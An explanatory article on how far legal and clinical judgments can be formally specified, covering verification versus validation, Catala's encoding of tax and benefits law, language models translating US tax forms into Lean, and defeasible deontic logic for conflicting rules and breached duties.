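# How much of legal and clinical reasoning can be formally specified

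## What does it mean to specify a professional judgment formally?

Formal specification means stating, in a language with exact meaning, which outputs of a program are correct for which inputs. Engineers use it to design computer chips and to find faults in software. Attempts to do the same for law go back at least to 1957, when the American legal scholar Layman Allen urged drafters to write statutes in symbolic logic (Ma and Wilson, *The Legislative Recipe*, 2021). *Computational Legal Studies Comes of Age* (Chau and Livermore, 2024) describes the medical counterpart, a system that stores the diagnostic criteria for many illnesses and compares them with a patient's symptoms. The most familiar legal example is tax-preparation software.

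Formal specification has a new use now that language models can draft legal and medical advice. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) argues that high accuracy is not enough for law and that legal AI should come with provable guarantees. A proof needs an exact statement to prove, so how far such guarantees reach depends on how much of a lawyer's or doctor's judgment people can state exactly.

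### Verification and validation

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defines a formal specification as "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do". An example is the tax rule that, for every income above 10,000, the tax due is 20 percent of the amount above 10,000. The precision comes from the formal language in which a specification is written. The glossary of *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes a formal language as having a syntax that determines which sentences are well formed and a semantics that ties each sentence to a mathematical object. Readers therefore don't have to guess what the writer meant.

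Verification means proving, or checking exhaustively, that a program meets its formal specification. Someone who has verified a tax calculator knows that it applies the 20 percent rate correctly to every income, including incomes nobody tested. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, contrasts proof with weaker checks. A test covers a finite list of inputs, and a check inside the running program catches an error only when an input triggers it.

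A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, does much of the proving. Given "the claimant is under 18" and "the claimant is over 65", it finds that no claimant fits both. To verify a program, an engineer gives the solver a description of the program and the statement that some output is wrong. If no values make all of this true, no input can produce a wrong output. If some values do, the engineer has a counterexample to inspect. Proof assistants such as Lean are used for arguments too intricate for a solver. They check every step of a formal proof that a person or a model has written. For example, Lean would reject a hundred-step proof that a family's benefit never falls when another child arrives if step 63 did not follow from the steps before it.

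Validation is the separate task of checking that the specification matches what the law, the guideline or the profession requires. A tax lawyer validates the formula above by comparing it with the statute, and may find that the legislature enacted 22 percent. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) includes the software engineer Barry Boehm's version of the contrast, that validation concerns "building the right product" and verification "building the product right".

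A program can pass verification and still be useless. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list, with a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The verifier has no access to the plain-language request, so the missing items don't affect its result. The paper's benchmark includes 182 versions of 62 small textbook programs, altered so that the formal contract and the plain-language description disagree, and all 182 pass verification.

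Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers had rated it strong. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists but did not require every shared item to appear in the result, so an empty list also satisfied it. Only an automated test revealed the omission. Lahiri concludes that only the user whose intention a specification records can decide whether it is right. That authority is harder to consult for a statute or a clinical guideline than for software with a single customer. The legislature that passed a statute may have dissolved, and courts may disagree about what its words mean.

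### The five steps of a decision

A professional who decides a case by a rule has to choose the rule, interpret it, establish the facts, derive the consequence, and decide whether to depart from the result. The traditional legal syllogism reduces these steps to a norm, a set of facts and a conclusion. COHUBICOL's *Legal reasoning and interpretation*, a reference page from a research project on law and computing, treats the syllogism as a test of whether a norm applies, not a method for finding the answer. Somebody must first choose the norm, then interpret the norm and the facts in light of each other.

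People mostly choose which rule applies outside the program. The program contains the rules its developers encoded, and a user who opens it has already decided that those rules govern the case. Software can suggest candidate rules or apply a written priority, such as "the later statute prevails", but a person normally decides whether a dispute over a broken boiler falls under housing law or consumer law and gives the program the answer.

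Reading the rule means deciding what its words and grammar mean, and a programmer's decision at this step can go unnoticed. Ma and Wilson report Allen's puzzle about the word "unless" in an American patent statute. "Y unless X" may mean only that Y holds when X is absent, or also that Y fails when X is present. If each of *n* conditions in a passage is open to two readings, the passage has 2ⁿ readings. Allen found eight for a single section on when a seller may rescind a sale, although courts tend to adopt just one, guided by the rest of the statute. A programmer who encodes the section has to pick one reading, and the program applies only that one.

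The facts reach the program in two forms. Some are data, such as a date on a letter or a number from a laboratory. Others are input judgments, which are conditions such as "the delay was reasonable" that a person or a model must judge true or false before the program can run. Input judgments date back to the field's best-known experiment, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, in which Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of the United Kingdom's citizenship statute into the programming language Prolog. Their program replaced each defined term with its definition until only undefined terms remained. The user supplied the facts for the concrete terms, and the program left the vague ones as conditions in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." Sergot and colleagues stressed that they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning. Some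 of the vagueness is deliberate. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists "reasonable" and "good faith" among the terms that resist formalization by design, a feature that legal philosophers call open texture.

The program itself derives the consequence, and this is the step to which proof applies. In Heydari and Leowald's proposed system, a language model translates legal texts into a formal language, and a separate checker accepts or rejects the translation. If the translation passes, the program's results follow from the formalized rules, though reasonable people may still dispute the premises.

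In the last step, a doctor or judge departs from the rule by setting its result aside for a reason the rule does not list. A program cannot take this step, because nobody wrote the reason down. This differs from applying a written exception, which a program can do. If a guideline includes the words "unless the patient is pregnant", a programmer can encode them as one more condition, and the program derives the consequence as before.

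Other accounts divide the work differently. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of tests for language models, uses four steps: spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it and concluding. It starts from a given set of facts, treats interpretation as a separate skill and has no step for departure. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022), in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, start earlier, with the evidence a court uses to decide which facts to accept. They also point out that even when nobody disputes what a company did to protect a trade secret, someone still has to decide whether those measures were adequate. None of the five well-known systems they compare covers the whole path from evidence to outcome. The British Nationality Act program handles only the last two layers, the legal issues and the outcome.

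### A tenant and a drug

Under an invented housing rule, a tenant may leave if the landlord does not repair a serious defect within a reasonable time. The rule might look like this in if-then form, with (J) after each input judgment.

```
IF    the tenant gave the landlord notice of defect D on date N
AND   D is serious                                     (J)
AND   the landlord has not properly repaired D by date T   (J)
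AND   the time from N to T is longer than reasonable   (J)
THEN  the tenant may leave on date T
```

The medical example is an invented prescribing rule under which a doctor starts a drug at a fixed dose if the patient's kidney function exceeds a threshold and the patient is not frail. Doctors usually express kidney function as eGFR, an estimate, based on a blood test, of how fast the kidneys filter blood.

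```
IF    the patient's eGFR is above 30
AND   the patient is not frail                         (J)
THEN  start the drug at 10 mg a day
```

| Step | Tenant | Drug | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the rule | This rule governs, and no clause in the lease displaces it | This guideline fits the patient's main illness | A person, before the program runs |
| Reading it | The clock starts when the landlord receives notice | "Kidney function" means the latest eGFR | The programmer, once for all cases |
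| Establishing the facts | Notice on 1 March; no proper repair by 20 April; serious defect; unreasonable delay | eGFR of 42; not frail | Records supply the data, a person or a model the input judgments |
| Deriving the consequence | The tenant may leave | Start 10 mg a day | The program |
| Deciding whether to depart | The tenant had locked out the landlord's plumber | The patient has surgery tomorrow | A person, after the program runs |

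The housing formula includes notice, which the invented rule it came from doesn't mention. The programmer added it because a time limit needs a starting point. The date of notice is not always plain data, though. California has a real rule of this type that accepts "written or oral notice", according to the text on FindLaw. If the landlord and tenant disagree about what one of them said on the telephone, the first line of the formula also needs a (J).

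Replacing "reasonable" with a number would remove the (J) from the time limit, but the California statute provides only a limited presumption. According to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1942*, a tenant who makes a repair and deducts its cost from the rent is presumed to have waited a reasonable time if they act after the 30th day following notice. The presumption's wording does not extend to tenants who move out, and even where it applies, contrary evidence can rebut it. If a programmer wrote "more than 30 days" into a rule about moving out, the program could pass verification and still fail validation.

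Numerical conditions are much easier to handle. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for England, sorts adults with type 2 diabetes by eGFR in *Initial medicines* (2026). Above 30, doctors should offer metformin with an SGLT-2 inhibitor, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more sugar. From 20 up to and including 30, they should offer one of two named SGLT-2 inhibitors with a drug from another class. Below 20, they should consider a drug from that other class alone. A solver can instantly confirm that every possible eGFR falls into exactly one band. If the middle band had stopped just short of 30, the solver would have returned 30 as the only value without advice.

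Applying these bands still requires input judgments. The advice for the top band changes if a patient cannot tolerate metformin, so somebody has to determine whether they can. Diabetes on the Net, which summarizes the 2026 guideline for clinicians, also advises caution with SGLT-2 inhibitors in frail people. For a patient with several other conditions, such as heart failure and obesity, it advises the clinician to discuss with the patient which condition to treat first. That conversation is part of choosing the rule, the first step, which comes before applying any threshold.

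Both formulas also leave open what follows when one of their conditions fails. A frail patient might need a lower dose, a different drug or no drug at all. Suppose a specification requires only that the housing program never output "may leave" unless all the conditions hold. A program that refuses every tenant meets it, just as the empty list met the specification for sorting.

### Measuring agreement on an input judgment

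If two doctors disagree about who is frail, the drug program will give them different answers for the same patient, however carefully someone has verified it. Researchers therefore ask two people to judge the same cases independently and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters the raters, since two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

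kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each call 30 of the same 100 patients frail and agree on 80 of them. Observed agreement is 0.80. If each doctor had assigned those verdicts at random, the probability that both would call a given patient frail would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the probability that both would say "not frail" would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

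Measured agreement on frailty varies with the method. In *Clinical Frailty Scale at presentation to the emergency department*, triage staff and a research team rated 850 patients on a nine-point scale and reached a weighted kappa of 0.73. A weighted kappa counts a one-point difference as a much smaller disagreement than a five-point one, so it does not measure how often the raters would split on the yes-or-no question in the drug rule. *A clinical frailty scale obtained from MDT discussion performs poorly* compared ratings of people on dialysis from multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings with a more objective assessment on the same scale, and found minimal agreement. Even a high kappa would not show that the ratings are correct, because two raters who share a mistaken idea of frailty will agree with each other.

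### Computable versus specified

To settle such disagreements, a hospital might train a neural network on the records of 10,000 patients, each labeled "frail" or "not frail" by a specialist. The network would classify any new patient, and would always give the same answer for the same record. Frailty would then be computable but still not specified, because no statement independent of the training data determines which answers are correct.

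A toy example in Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), shows the difference. Bollig presents two tiny networks with the same structure and different weights. For the first, a line of algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Anyone can calculate the second network's output for any pair of numbers, but whether 3.049 is a mistake depends on the specification, which the weights do not contain. It is wrong if the specification is "return the larger number" and acceptable if the specification is "come within 0.1 of the larger number", while 92.79 is wrong under both.

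For many tasks that people give to neural networks, nobody can write the missing statement. Bollig gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures. To specify it, someone would have to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses the example of pedestrian detection and suggests that data may sometimes be the only way to specify what a system should do. Used as a specification of frailty, the hospital's 10,000 labels would fix the answers only for those 10,000 patients, and countless functions match all of those labels but give different answers for the next patient. A proof that the network reproduced every label would not show that it was right about anyone else, and the specialists' errors would count as correct.

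The same distinction applies in law between what Chau and Livermore call law-as-code, which represents rules in executable form, and law-as-data, which looks for patterns in legal texts. Law-as-data includes models that predict how courts will decide. Researchers can measure how often these predictions match later judgments, but a court can be wrong about the law, so an accurate prediction is not necessarily a correct legal answer.

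People can still specify parts of what a trained system does. Bollig mentions robustness, which means that a small change in a picture does not entirely change its classification. Seshia and colleagues recommend stating requirements for the whole system around the learned component. For example, it is easy to require that a self-driving car keep a minimum distance from every object, even though it is hard to define what its vision module should recognize. For the drug rule, a hospital that used a network to assess frailty could likewise require, and prove, that its software never recommends the 10 mg dose when the recorded eGFR is 30 or below, whatever the network outputs.

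## Which laws already run as code, and how are they translated?

Tax offices and benefits agencies have used software for decades, so large parts of tax and benefits law already run as code. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) reports that in 2021 the French income tax still depended on a system from 1990, with 80,000 lines in the tax authority's own programming language and 6,000 in C. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) counts only about a dozen programs that can calculate a US income tax return.

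Errors in such software affect many people at once. Nearly a million Americans received the wrong pandemic relief payment, or none, because the tax agency had implemented the rules incorrectly. Some French military families received paychecks of three cents. The military's pay rules contain 174 bonuses and supplements, and it had to scrap the software for them after three attempts to modernize it.

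### The British Nationality Act and its successors

The British Nationality Act program of 1986 applied a statute that determines citizenship rather than an amount of money. It ran into difficulty with exceptions. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as a citizen unless someone shows that the parents did not qualify. A program has to conclude that the child is a citizen when there is no evidence to the contrary, and withdraw that conclusion if such evidence turns up. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic, because a new fact can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in classical logic.

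Large organizations did not adopt logic programming for their legal software. Merigoux and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of translating law and to the social gap between lawyers and programmers. The program's structure also made it harder to check, because its developers worked from a diagram of the Act's conditions and the code did not appear alongside the statute's text.

The later rules-as-code movement, which publishes or drafts legislation in executable form, mostly covers narrower material, such as taxes, family benefits, pensions and fixed penalties. In France, the open-source project OpenFisca supplies code for an official benefits simulator. Publicodes, a French programming language, writes each rule as a short formula that non-programmers can read, such as "net salary: gross salary − contributions". The reported total of several million Publicodes simulations a month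 includes those from a carbon-footprint calculator as well as from legal tools for business owners and employees.

### Section 121 and its code

Catala is a programming language from Inria, the French national research institute for computer science. A programmer copies the statute into a file and writes the code for each paragraph directly beneath it. At French agencies, lawyers have usually written a plain-language specification, which programmers turn into code, often without looking at the statute again. In interviews at one agency, Merigoux and colleagues heard that programmers then spent hours on the phone with the lawyers to clear up ambiguities. With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work through the same file together, and the lawyer reviews the code without having to write it.

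The main example in *Catala* is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some of the profit on a home sale from income tax. Under the general rule in paragraph (a), the seller must have owned the home for at least two years in total, and used it as a principal residence for at least two years in total, during the five years before the sale. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the tax-free profit at $250,000.

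Paragraph (b)(2)(A) raises the cap to $500,000 for a married couple filing a joint return if either spouse passes the ownership test, both pass the use test, and neither used the exemption on another sale in the previous two years. For other joint returns, (b)(2)(B) adds together the caps each spouse would have had if unmarried, and counts each as an owner for as long as either owned the home.

Suppose Ana makes a profit of $400,000 on a house that she has owned for four years and lived in for three.

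| Ana's situation | Cap | Tax-free | Taxable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | $250,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Files jointly with Ben, who also lived there for three years | $500,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Files jointly with Ben, who moved in a year before the sale | $250,000 + $0 | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Files jointly with Ben, who lived there for three years but used the exemption on his own flat 18 months ago | $250,000 + $0 | $250,000 | $150,000 |

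In the second row, Ben's name does not have to be on the deed, because one owner is enough. In the third row, he fails the use test, so the couple loses the $500,000 cap. They can then claim only the sum of the exemptions each would get if unmarried, and Ben would get none.

A programmer has to make decisions to translate even paragraph (a). The statute's "2 years" can mean 730 or 731 days. Catala has no built-in conversion from years to days, so the team had to look up the answer, and found a regulation that supports 730. The team also had to decide whether the periods of ownership and use must overlap. They need not, so the program stores them as separate lists of dates. For example, a tenant passes both tests if she lives in a flat for two years, buys it, and then lets it to someone else for two years before selling it, even though she never lived there as its owner.

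Merigoux and colleagues encoded the section as far as (b)(4), about 15 percent of its text, in four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers. They expect the rest to be a long tail of special cases. But some of those cases will depend on judgments that a person must supply as input. For example, paragraph (c) gives a partial exemption to certain people who sell early because of a job change, health or unforeseen circumstances.

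### The default calculus

Programmers usually test for special cases before the general case, while statutes state the general case first. Section 121, for example, sets a $250,000 cap and then gives the $500,000 cap as a special case. Catala keeps the statute's order. The programmer writes the $250,000 cap under (b)(1), then the $500,000 cap under (b)(2)(A), marked with the word "exception".

The Catala compiler, which translates Catala into other programming languages, then gathers all the statute's provisions on the cap into one expression. Such expressions belong to the default calculus, a small formal language for base rules with exceptions, and have the following form.

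```
⟨ exception 1, ..., exception n | condition :- value ⟩
```

The program evaluates the exceptions first, and there are four possible outcomes.

- If exactly one exception applies, the result is that exception's value.
- If two or more apply, the program stops with a conflict error.
- If none applies and the condition is true, the result is the value on the right.
- If none applies and the condition is false, the result is "empty", and any larger expression that contains this one treats it as an exception that does not apply.

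Ana's cap looks like this, with A standing for "the conditions of (b)(2)(A) hold".

```
⟨ ⟨ | A :- $500,000 ⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩
```

When Ana is single, A is false and the inner expression is empty. The outer condition is always true, so the cap is $250,000. When she and Ben meet the conditions, the inner expression gives $500,000, and the program never reaches the base rule.

A conflict would arise if Congress added a $600,000 cap for homes in a disaster area without mentioning joint returns. The programmer would add a second exception, with D standing for "disaster area".

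```
⟨ ⟨ | A :- $500,000 ⟩, ⟨ | D :- $600,000 ⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩
```

A single seller in a disaster area gets $600,000. For a qualifying couple in the same area both exceptions apply, and the program stops and points to the two competing passages. An ordinary chain of if-statements would have applied whichever cap the programmer happened to write first, and nobody would have noticed that the law was unclear. If a lawyer concludes that the disaster rule should win, the programmer makes it an exception to the joint-return rule:

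```
⟨ ⟨ ⟨ | D :- $600,000 ⟩ | A :- $500,000 ⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩
```

The error appears only when someone runs a case that meets both conditions. If no test case includes a couple in a disaster area, the error stays hidden until such a couple files a return.

Catala's priorities are also fixed when the programmer writes them. Its designers first tried a more general logic in which priorities could depend on the case, but dropped it because they found it nearly impossible to explain and no statute they had examined needed it. Disputes over which of two laws or precedents prevails may need richer systems, such as defeasible deontic logic.

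### What the F* proof covers

The compiler first collects the scattered definitions into expressions like those above and sorts them so that the program calculates each quantity before using it. If two quantities depend on each other, the compiler rejects the program. Otherwise, it turns each section of the statute into an ordinary function. Finally, it replaces the default calculus, which mainstream programming languages lack, with instructions they support.

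Merigoux and colleagues used the proof assistant F* to prove that the final stage is correct, meaning that if an expression in the default calculus evaluates to some value, its translation evaluates to the same value. The proof took one person a month and is about 3,500 lines long. While writing it, the team discovered that the theorem they had first planned to prove was false, so they proved a weaker one that still gave the guarantee they wanted.

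The proof leaves out the earlier stages and some features of the language. It also covers a separate copy of the translation, about 100 lines long, which the team compared by eye with the version in the working compiler. A proof about the compiler also cannot catch a mistake in encoding the statute.

The lawyers who read the code have to catch that sort of error. Merigoux and colleagues tested this on 18 law students with no programming experience, in a two-hour session. The students read the Catala version of section 121(a), in which the team had deliberately reversed a comparison so that "at most" became "at least". After a discussion with the team, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, and two of the seven had spotted the error. The result is encouraging after such a short introduction, as the team says, but the other five were ready to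 certify code that contained the error.

### Catala in the French administration

Merigoux and colleagues then encoded the whole calculation of French family benefits, which is set out in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. The program has to count the dependent children, find the base amount from the family's income and place of residence, adjust it if parents share custody, and apply special rules near the age and income limits. It is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law.

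The team ran test cases through its own program and the official online simulator, and the results agreed. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the researchers also read its source code in OpenFisca and found a bug that their tests had missed. The law exempts families with one child in the overseas territories from the income cap, but OpenFisca applied the cap to them. Its developers fixed the code after the team reported the bug.

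That bug affected the simulator's estimates of what families would receive. CNAF, the national family benefits fund, calculates the actual payments in its own system, CRISTAL, at least for housing benefits, according to Merigoux (2022). For those benefits, any replacement would have to handle six modes of calculation and four formulas. The benefits total about €18 billion a year and go to more than 5.5 million recipients.

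As of 2026, the French state appears to be testing Catala without yet relying on it. Université Paris-Saclay's *The "Catala" project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) lists two proofs of concept, one with CNAF and one with DGFiP, the tax authority, and mentions no use in production. Catala's documentation still describes the language as a research project with an unstable compiler. For the live income tax system, DGFiP chose Mlang, a new compiler for its existing code, which is written in the in-house language from 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* presents Mlang and reports that DGFiP was officially moving to it.

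DGFiP's trial with Catala shows how an agency can manage the interpretation of a statute. On the project's issue tracker, DGFiP has separate labels for questions that need a legal interpretation, questions still under legal research, and interpretations the authority has validated. The programmers therefore don't have to settle the meaning of the tax code on their own, and anyone who later doubts a line of code can look up who approved the interpretation behind it.

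### Translating tax forms with language models

Translating laws into code by hand is slow. Direct File, a tax filing system built by the IRS, the US tax agency, took more than two years and cost at least $16 million. The cost figure comes from *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to translate tax forms into code instead.

A tax form consists of cells, and the official instructions explain how to fill in each one. Han and colleagues used software to extract the cells from a form and create an empty function for each in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A language model then read the form and its instructions and wrote the functions. The team ran the program on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, and compared every cell with the expected value. When a cell was wrong, the model rewrote its function and the team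 ran the program again, for up to 20 rounds. They then froze the program and tested it on returns from TaxCalcBench that they had not used for repairs.

The finished program has more than 10,000 lines and covers 26 federal and state forms. Some cells depend on a chain of 30 calculations, so one early mistake can make the refund wrong. Han and colleagues say certified public accountants prepared the test returns, but Bock and colleagues, who published the original set for 2024, credit tax software analysts and call the returns fairly simple. The returns contain invented data and cover only federal taxes.

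The table gives the percentage of test returns with every checked cell correct. In the first two columns, the model filled in the returns without writing a program. "One pass" means the model wrote the program once, without repairing it. In self-debugging, a common method, the model received the results of running its program and revised the program without being told which function was at fault. The last column gives results for the cell-by-cell repair described above.

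| Tax year and model | Direct | Direct with web search | One pass | Self-debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, GPT-6 | 38.0 | 66.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2025, Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.0 | 64.0 | 52.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| 2025, Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| 2025, Kimi K3 | 6.0 | – | 62.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| 2025, GPT-5.5 | – | – | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95.0 |
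| 2025, Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 27.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 2025, Qwen 3.6 8B | – | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2024, GPT-6 | – | – | 100.0 | 86.3 | 100.0 |
| 2024, Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 92.2 | 76.5 | 92.2 |
| 2024, GPT-5.5 | – | – | 29.4 | 72.5 | 35.3 |

A strong model clearly does better when it writes a program. GPT-6 calculated at most two thirds of the 2025 returns correctly when it worked directly, but its program got all of them right after repairs. The evidence for cell-by-cell repair is weaker. It greatly improved GPT-5.5's results for 2025, but GPT-6 did just as well with ordinary self-debugging that year, and both Claude models and Kimi K3 did better with self-debugging.

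Self-debugging can also do harm. GPT-6's first program for 2024 was perfect, but self-debugging reduced its score to 86.3 percent. GPT-5.5's program for the same year got 91.4 percent of cells right, but every return with a refund failed because the program mishandled the refund line.

Han and colleagues report a test set of 51 returns in both years. The 2024 scores fit that size, but most of the 2025 scores cannot come from 51 returns. A score of 95.0 percent, for example, would require 48.45 correct returns. All the 2025 scores for written programs fit a set of 40 returns (38 of 40 is 95 percent), and the scores for direct answers fit a set of 50 (33 of 50 is 66 percent).

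The paper's headline comparison therefore seems to be based on different numbers of returns, with 66 percent correct out of 50 and 100 percent correct out of 40. The gap is probably still real. If the 40 returns were among the 50, GPT-6 with web search got at most 33 of them right, or 82.5 percent.

Repair and testing were also not quite separate. The model's repair instructions stated that the reference program rounds to whole dollars for returns from TaxCalcBench. This revealed no returns or tax rules, but a rounding difference can make a cell fail a strict comparison.

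### Correct on the tests, correct in law

A program that passes every test return may still be wrong about a taxpayer unlike any in the tests. One function in the Lean program calculates the 2025 limit on the deduction for state and local taxes. The limit for most filers is $40,000, reduced by 30 percent of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. Someone with an income of $550,000 can deduct up to $25,000. If none of the test returns had an income above $500,000, a program that left out the reduction would score 100 percent.

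Han and colleagues measured how much of the program their tests reached. The 2025 repair returns reached 93.3 percent of the cells but only 44 percent of the branches, which are the alternative paths a program can take at each "if". The test returns reached 73 percent of the branches, so a perfect score on them is no evidence that the other 27 percent are correct.

Proof can cover the paths that tests miss, so the team tried it on a small random sample of 50 cells from Claude Opus 5.5's programs. For each one, an AI coding agent had to either prove in Lean that the function always agreed with the reference version or find an input on which the two differed. The agent proved agreement for 43 cells and found counterexamples for seven.

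Six of the seven were errors by Claude Opus 5.5. On a Virginia form, for example, its function searched for a spouse's date of birth under a label that lacked a colon, didn't find it, and so never granted the exemption for a spouse over 65. In the seventh case, the reference version was wrong. It gave widowed taxpayers an amount of $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000, so proving that another function agreed with it would have confirmed the wrong amount.

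A program that matched the IRS instructions on every possible input would still be wrong about the law if a court decided that the IRS had misread a provision. In writing the instructions, the IRS has already resolved the statute's ambiguities and reduced it to steps that an ordinary taxpayer can follow. Han and colleagues chose forms for this reason, and acknowledge that forms carry less legal authority than statutes and regulations.

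An example from Bock and colleagues shows that the instructions contain rules that can't be derived from the tax rates. For a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000 in 2024, the rates of 10 and 12 percent give a tax of $2,789. But the instructions require everyone with an income below $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792 because everyone in the $26,000 to $26,050 band pays the tax due at its midpoint. Language models often applied the rates instead and were marked wrong.

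*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) left more of the interpretation to the models, giving them sections of the tax statutes and a description of a case in plain text, without the agency's step-by-step instructions. This is closer to what Catala's users do with a lawyer beside them, and different people may formalize the same passage differently.

### Why tax and benefits law translate well

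Most inputs to a tax or benefits calculation are numbers, dates, yes-or-no answers or choices from a short list, such as "single" or "married filing jointly". A program can compare and add these without anyone interpreting them. Numbers also let a lawyer and a programmer check each other's work on concrete cases, though they are not enough on their own, as the French military's payroll showed. The repair method for tax forms depends on them too, because it compares a program's output with a known answer, cell by cell.

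The facts a rule needs also tend to be on record before anyone applies it. An American employer reports wages on a standard form, and TaxCalcBench assumes that somebody has already collected all such documents and entered them without error. France has gone further with nursery fees. In July 2026 the state introduced a service, described in Clubic's *Pour les crèches, l'État sort une API* (2026), that calculates a family's fee from income data that CNAF and the tax authority already hold. The 495,600 families affected each year need not supply any documents.

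Many of the definitions are also closed, meaning that the legislature or an agency has settled in advance what counts. Two years means 730 days for the tests in section 121, for example. The IRS also collects the latest changes in new forms and instructions every year. When a definition is unclear, a single agency can usually choose a reading and apply it to millions of cases, although a court may later overrule it. The number of cases also makes careful translation worth the expense.

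People still have to make some judgments and enter them as data. The Catala program for section 121 takes a list of the periods in which a seller used the house as a principal residence. If the seller divided each week between a country house and a city flat, the hardest question is which home was the principal one. The seller or an accountant has to answer it before the program can count the days toward the required 730.

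## Can arguments from conflicting rules and precedents be formalized?

Logicians can formalize most of the reasoning once somebody has stated the rules, ranked the conflicting ones and listed the relevant facts of each precedent, but supplying those inputs is harder. Catala covers only a small part of this reasoning. Its designers did not build it to represent broken duties or precedents that only partly match a new case.

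### Rules that defeat other rules

Defeasible deontic logic combines defeasible logic, which handles rules with exceptions, with deontic logic, which represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions. In an Australian experiment, three legally trained coders used it to encode parts of a copyright statute. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, distinguish three types of rule.

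- A strict rule has no exceptions. Anyone under 18 is a minor, for example.
- A defeasible rule gives its conclusion unless there is evidence to the contrary. Someone who signs a lease normally owes the rent.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish the opposite. Signs that a signature may be forged stop the program from concluding that the tenant agreed to the lease, but they do not show that the tenant refused.

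A separate list, the superiority relation, records which rule wins when two conflict. Cristani and colleagues give the example of a traffic law that bans U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. With the priority written out, the law looks like this.

```
r1: at traffic lights   ⇒  must not make a U-turn
r2: U-turn sign         ⇒  may make a U-turn
r2 > r1
```

To derive a conclusion, the program first looks for a supporting rule whose conditions hold. It then checks that every rule for the opposite conclusion either fails to apply or loses to a stronger rule supporting the original conclusion. At lights with no sign, only r1 applies, so the driver must not turn. At lights with a sign, both rules apply and r2 wins. If the programmer forgets the last line, the program derives neither the ban nor the permission. Catala stops with an error when two exceptions conflict, whereas a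 defeasible reasoner leaves the question open and continues with the rest of the case.

One side can win even if none of its rules overrides all the opposing ones. If a landlord relies on a clause in the lease and on a local custom, the tenant can win with a statute that overrides the clause and a court ruling that overrides the custom.

### Duties that arise from a breach

Much of the law concerns what people must do after they have broken a rule. Defeasible deontic logic represents these duties as a chain, written with ⊗. "Deliver ⊗ refund" means that a supplier must deliver the goods and, failing that, refund the price. A program using this logic derives the duty to refund only after it has established that the supplier had a duty to deliver and did not do so.

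Standard deontic logic, the older and simpler system, mishandles such secondary duties. It takes "the supplier must deliver" to mean that the supplier delivers in every ideal world (one where everybody does what they should). The philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed out the resulting problem in 1963. A commercial version of his puzzle has four sentences.

1. The supplier must deliver the goods.
2. It must be the case that, if the supplier delivers, it sends an invoice.
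3. If the supplier does not deliver, it must not send an invoice.
4. The supplier does not deliver.

These four sentences are compatible, and a lawyer would see nothing odd in them, but they lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic. Sentences 1 and 2 imply that the supplier must send an invoice, because in every ideal world it delivers and therefore sends one. Sentences 3 and 4 imply that it must not send one. The logic has an axiom against contradictory obligations, so these two conclusions cannot both hold.

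Rewriting sentence 3 in the style of sentence 2 removes the contradiction but makes the sentence useless. "It must be the case that, if the supplier does not deliver, it sends no invoice" is true because no ideal world contains a failure to deliver. For the same reason, the sentence would still be true if "no invoice" were replaced with "two invoices".

In defeasible deontic logic, the rules are as follows.

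```
r1:                    ⇒  must deliver ⊗ must refund
r2: delivers           ⇒  must send an invoice
r3: does not deliver   ⇒  must not send an invoice
```

Given that the supplier has not delivered, the program derives a duty to deliver, a duty to refund the price and a duty not to send an invoice. The supplier has broken the first of these. Rule r2 does not apply, because it requires a delivery and the program has derived only a duty to deliver.

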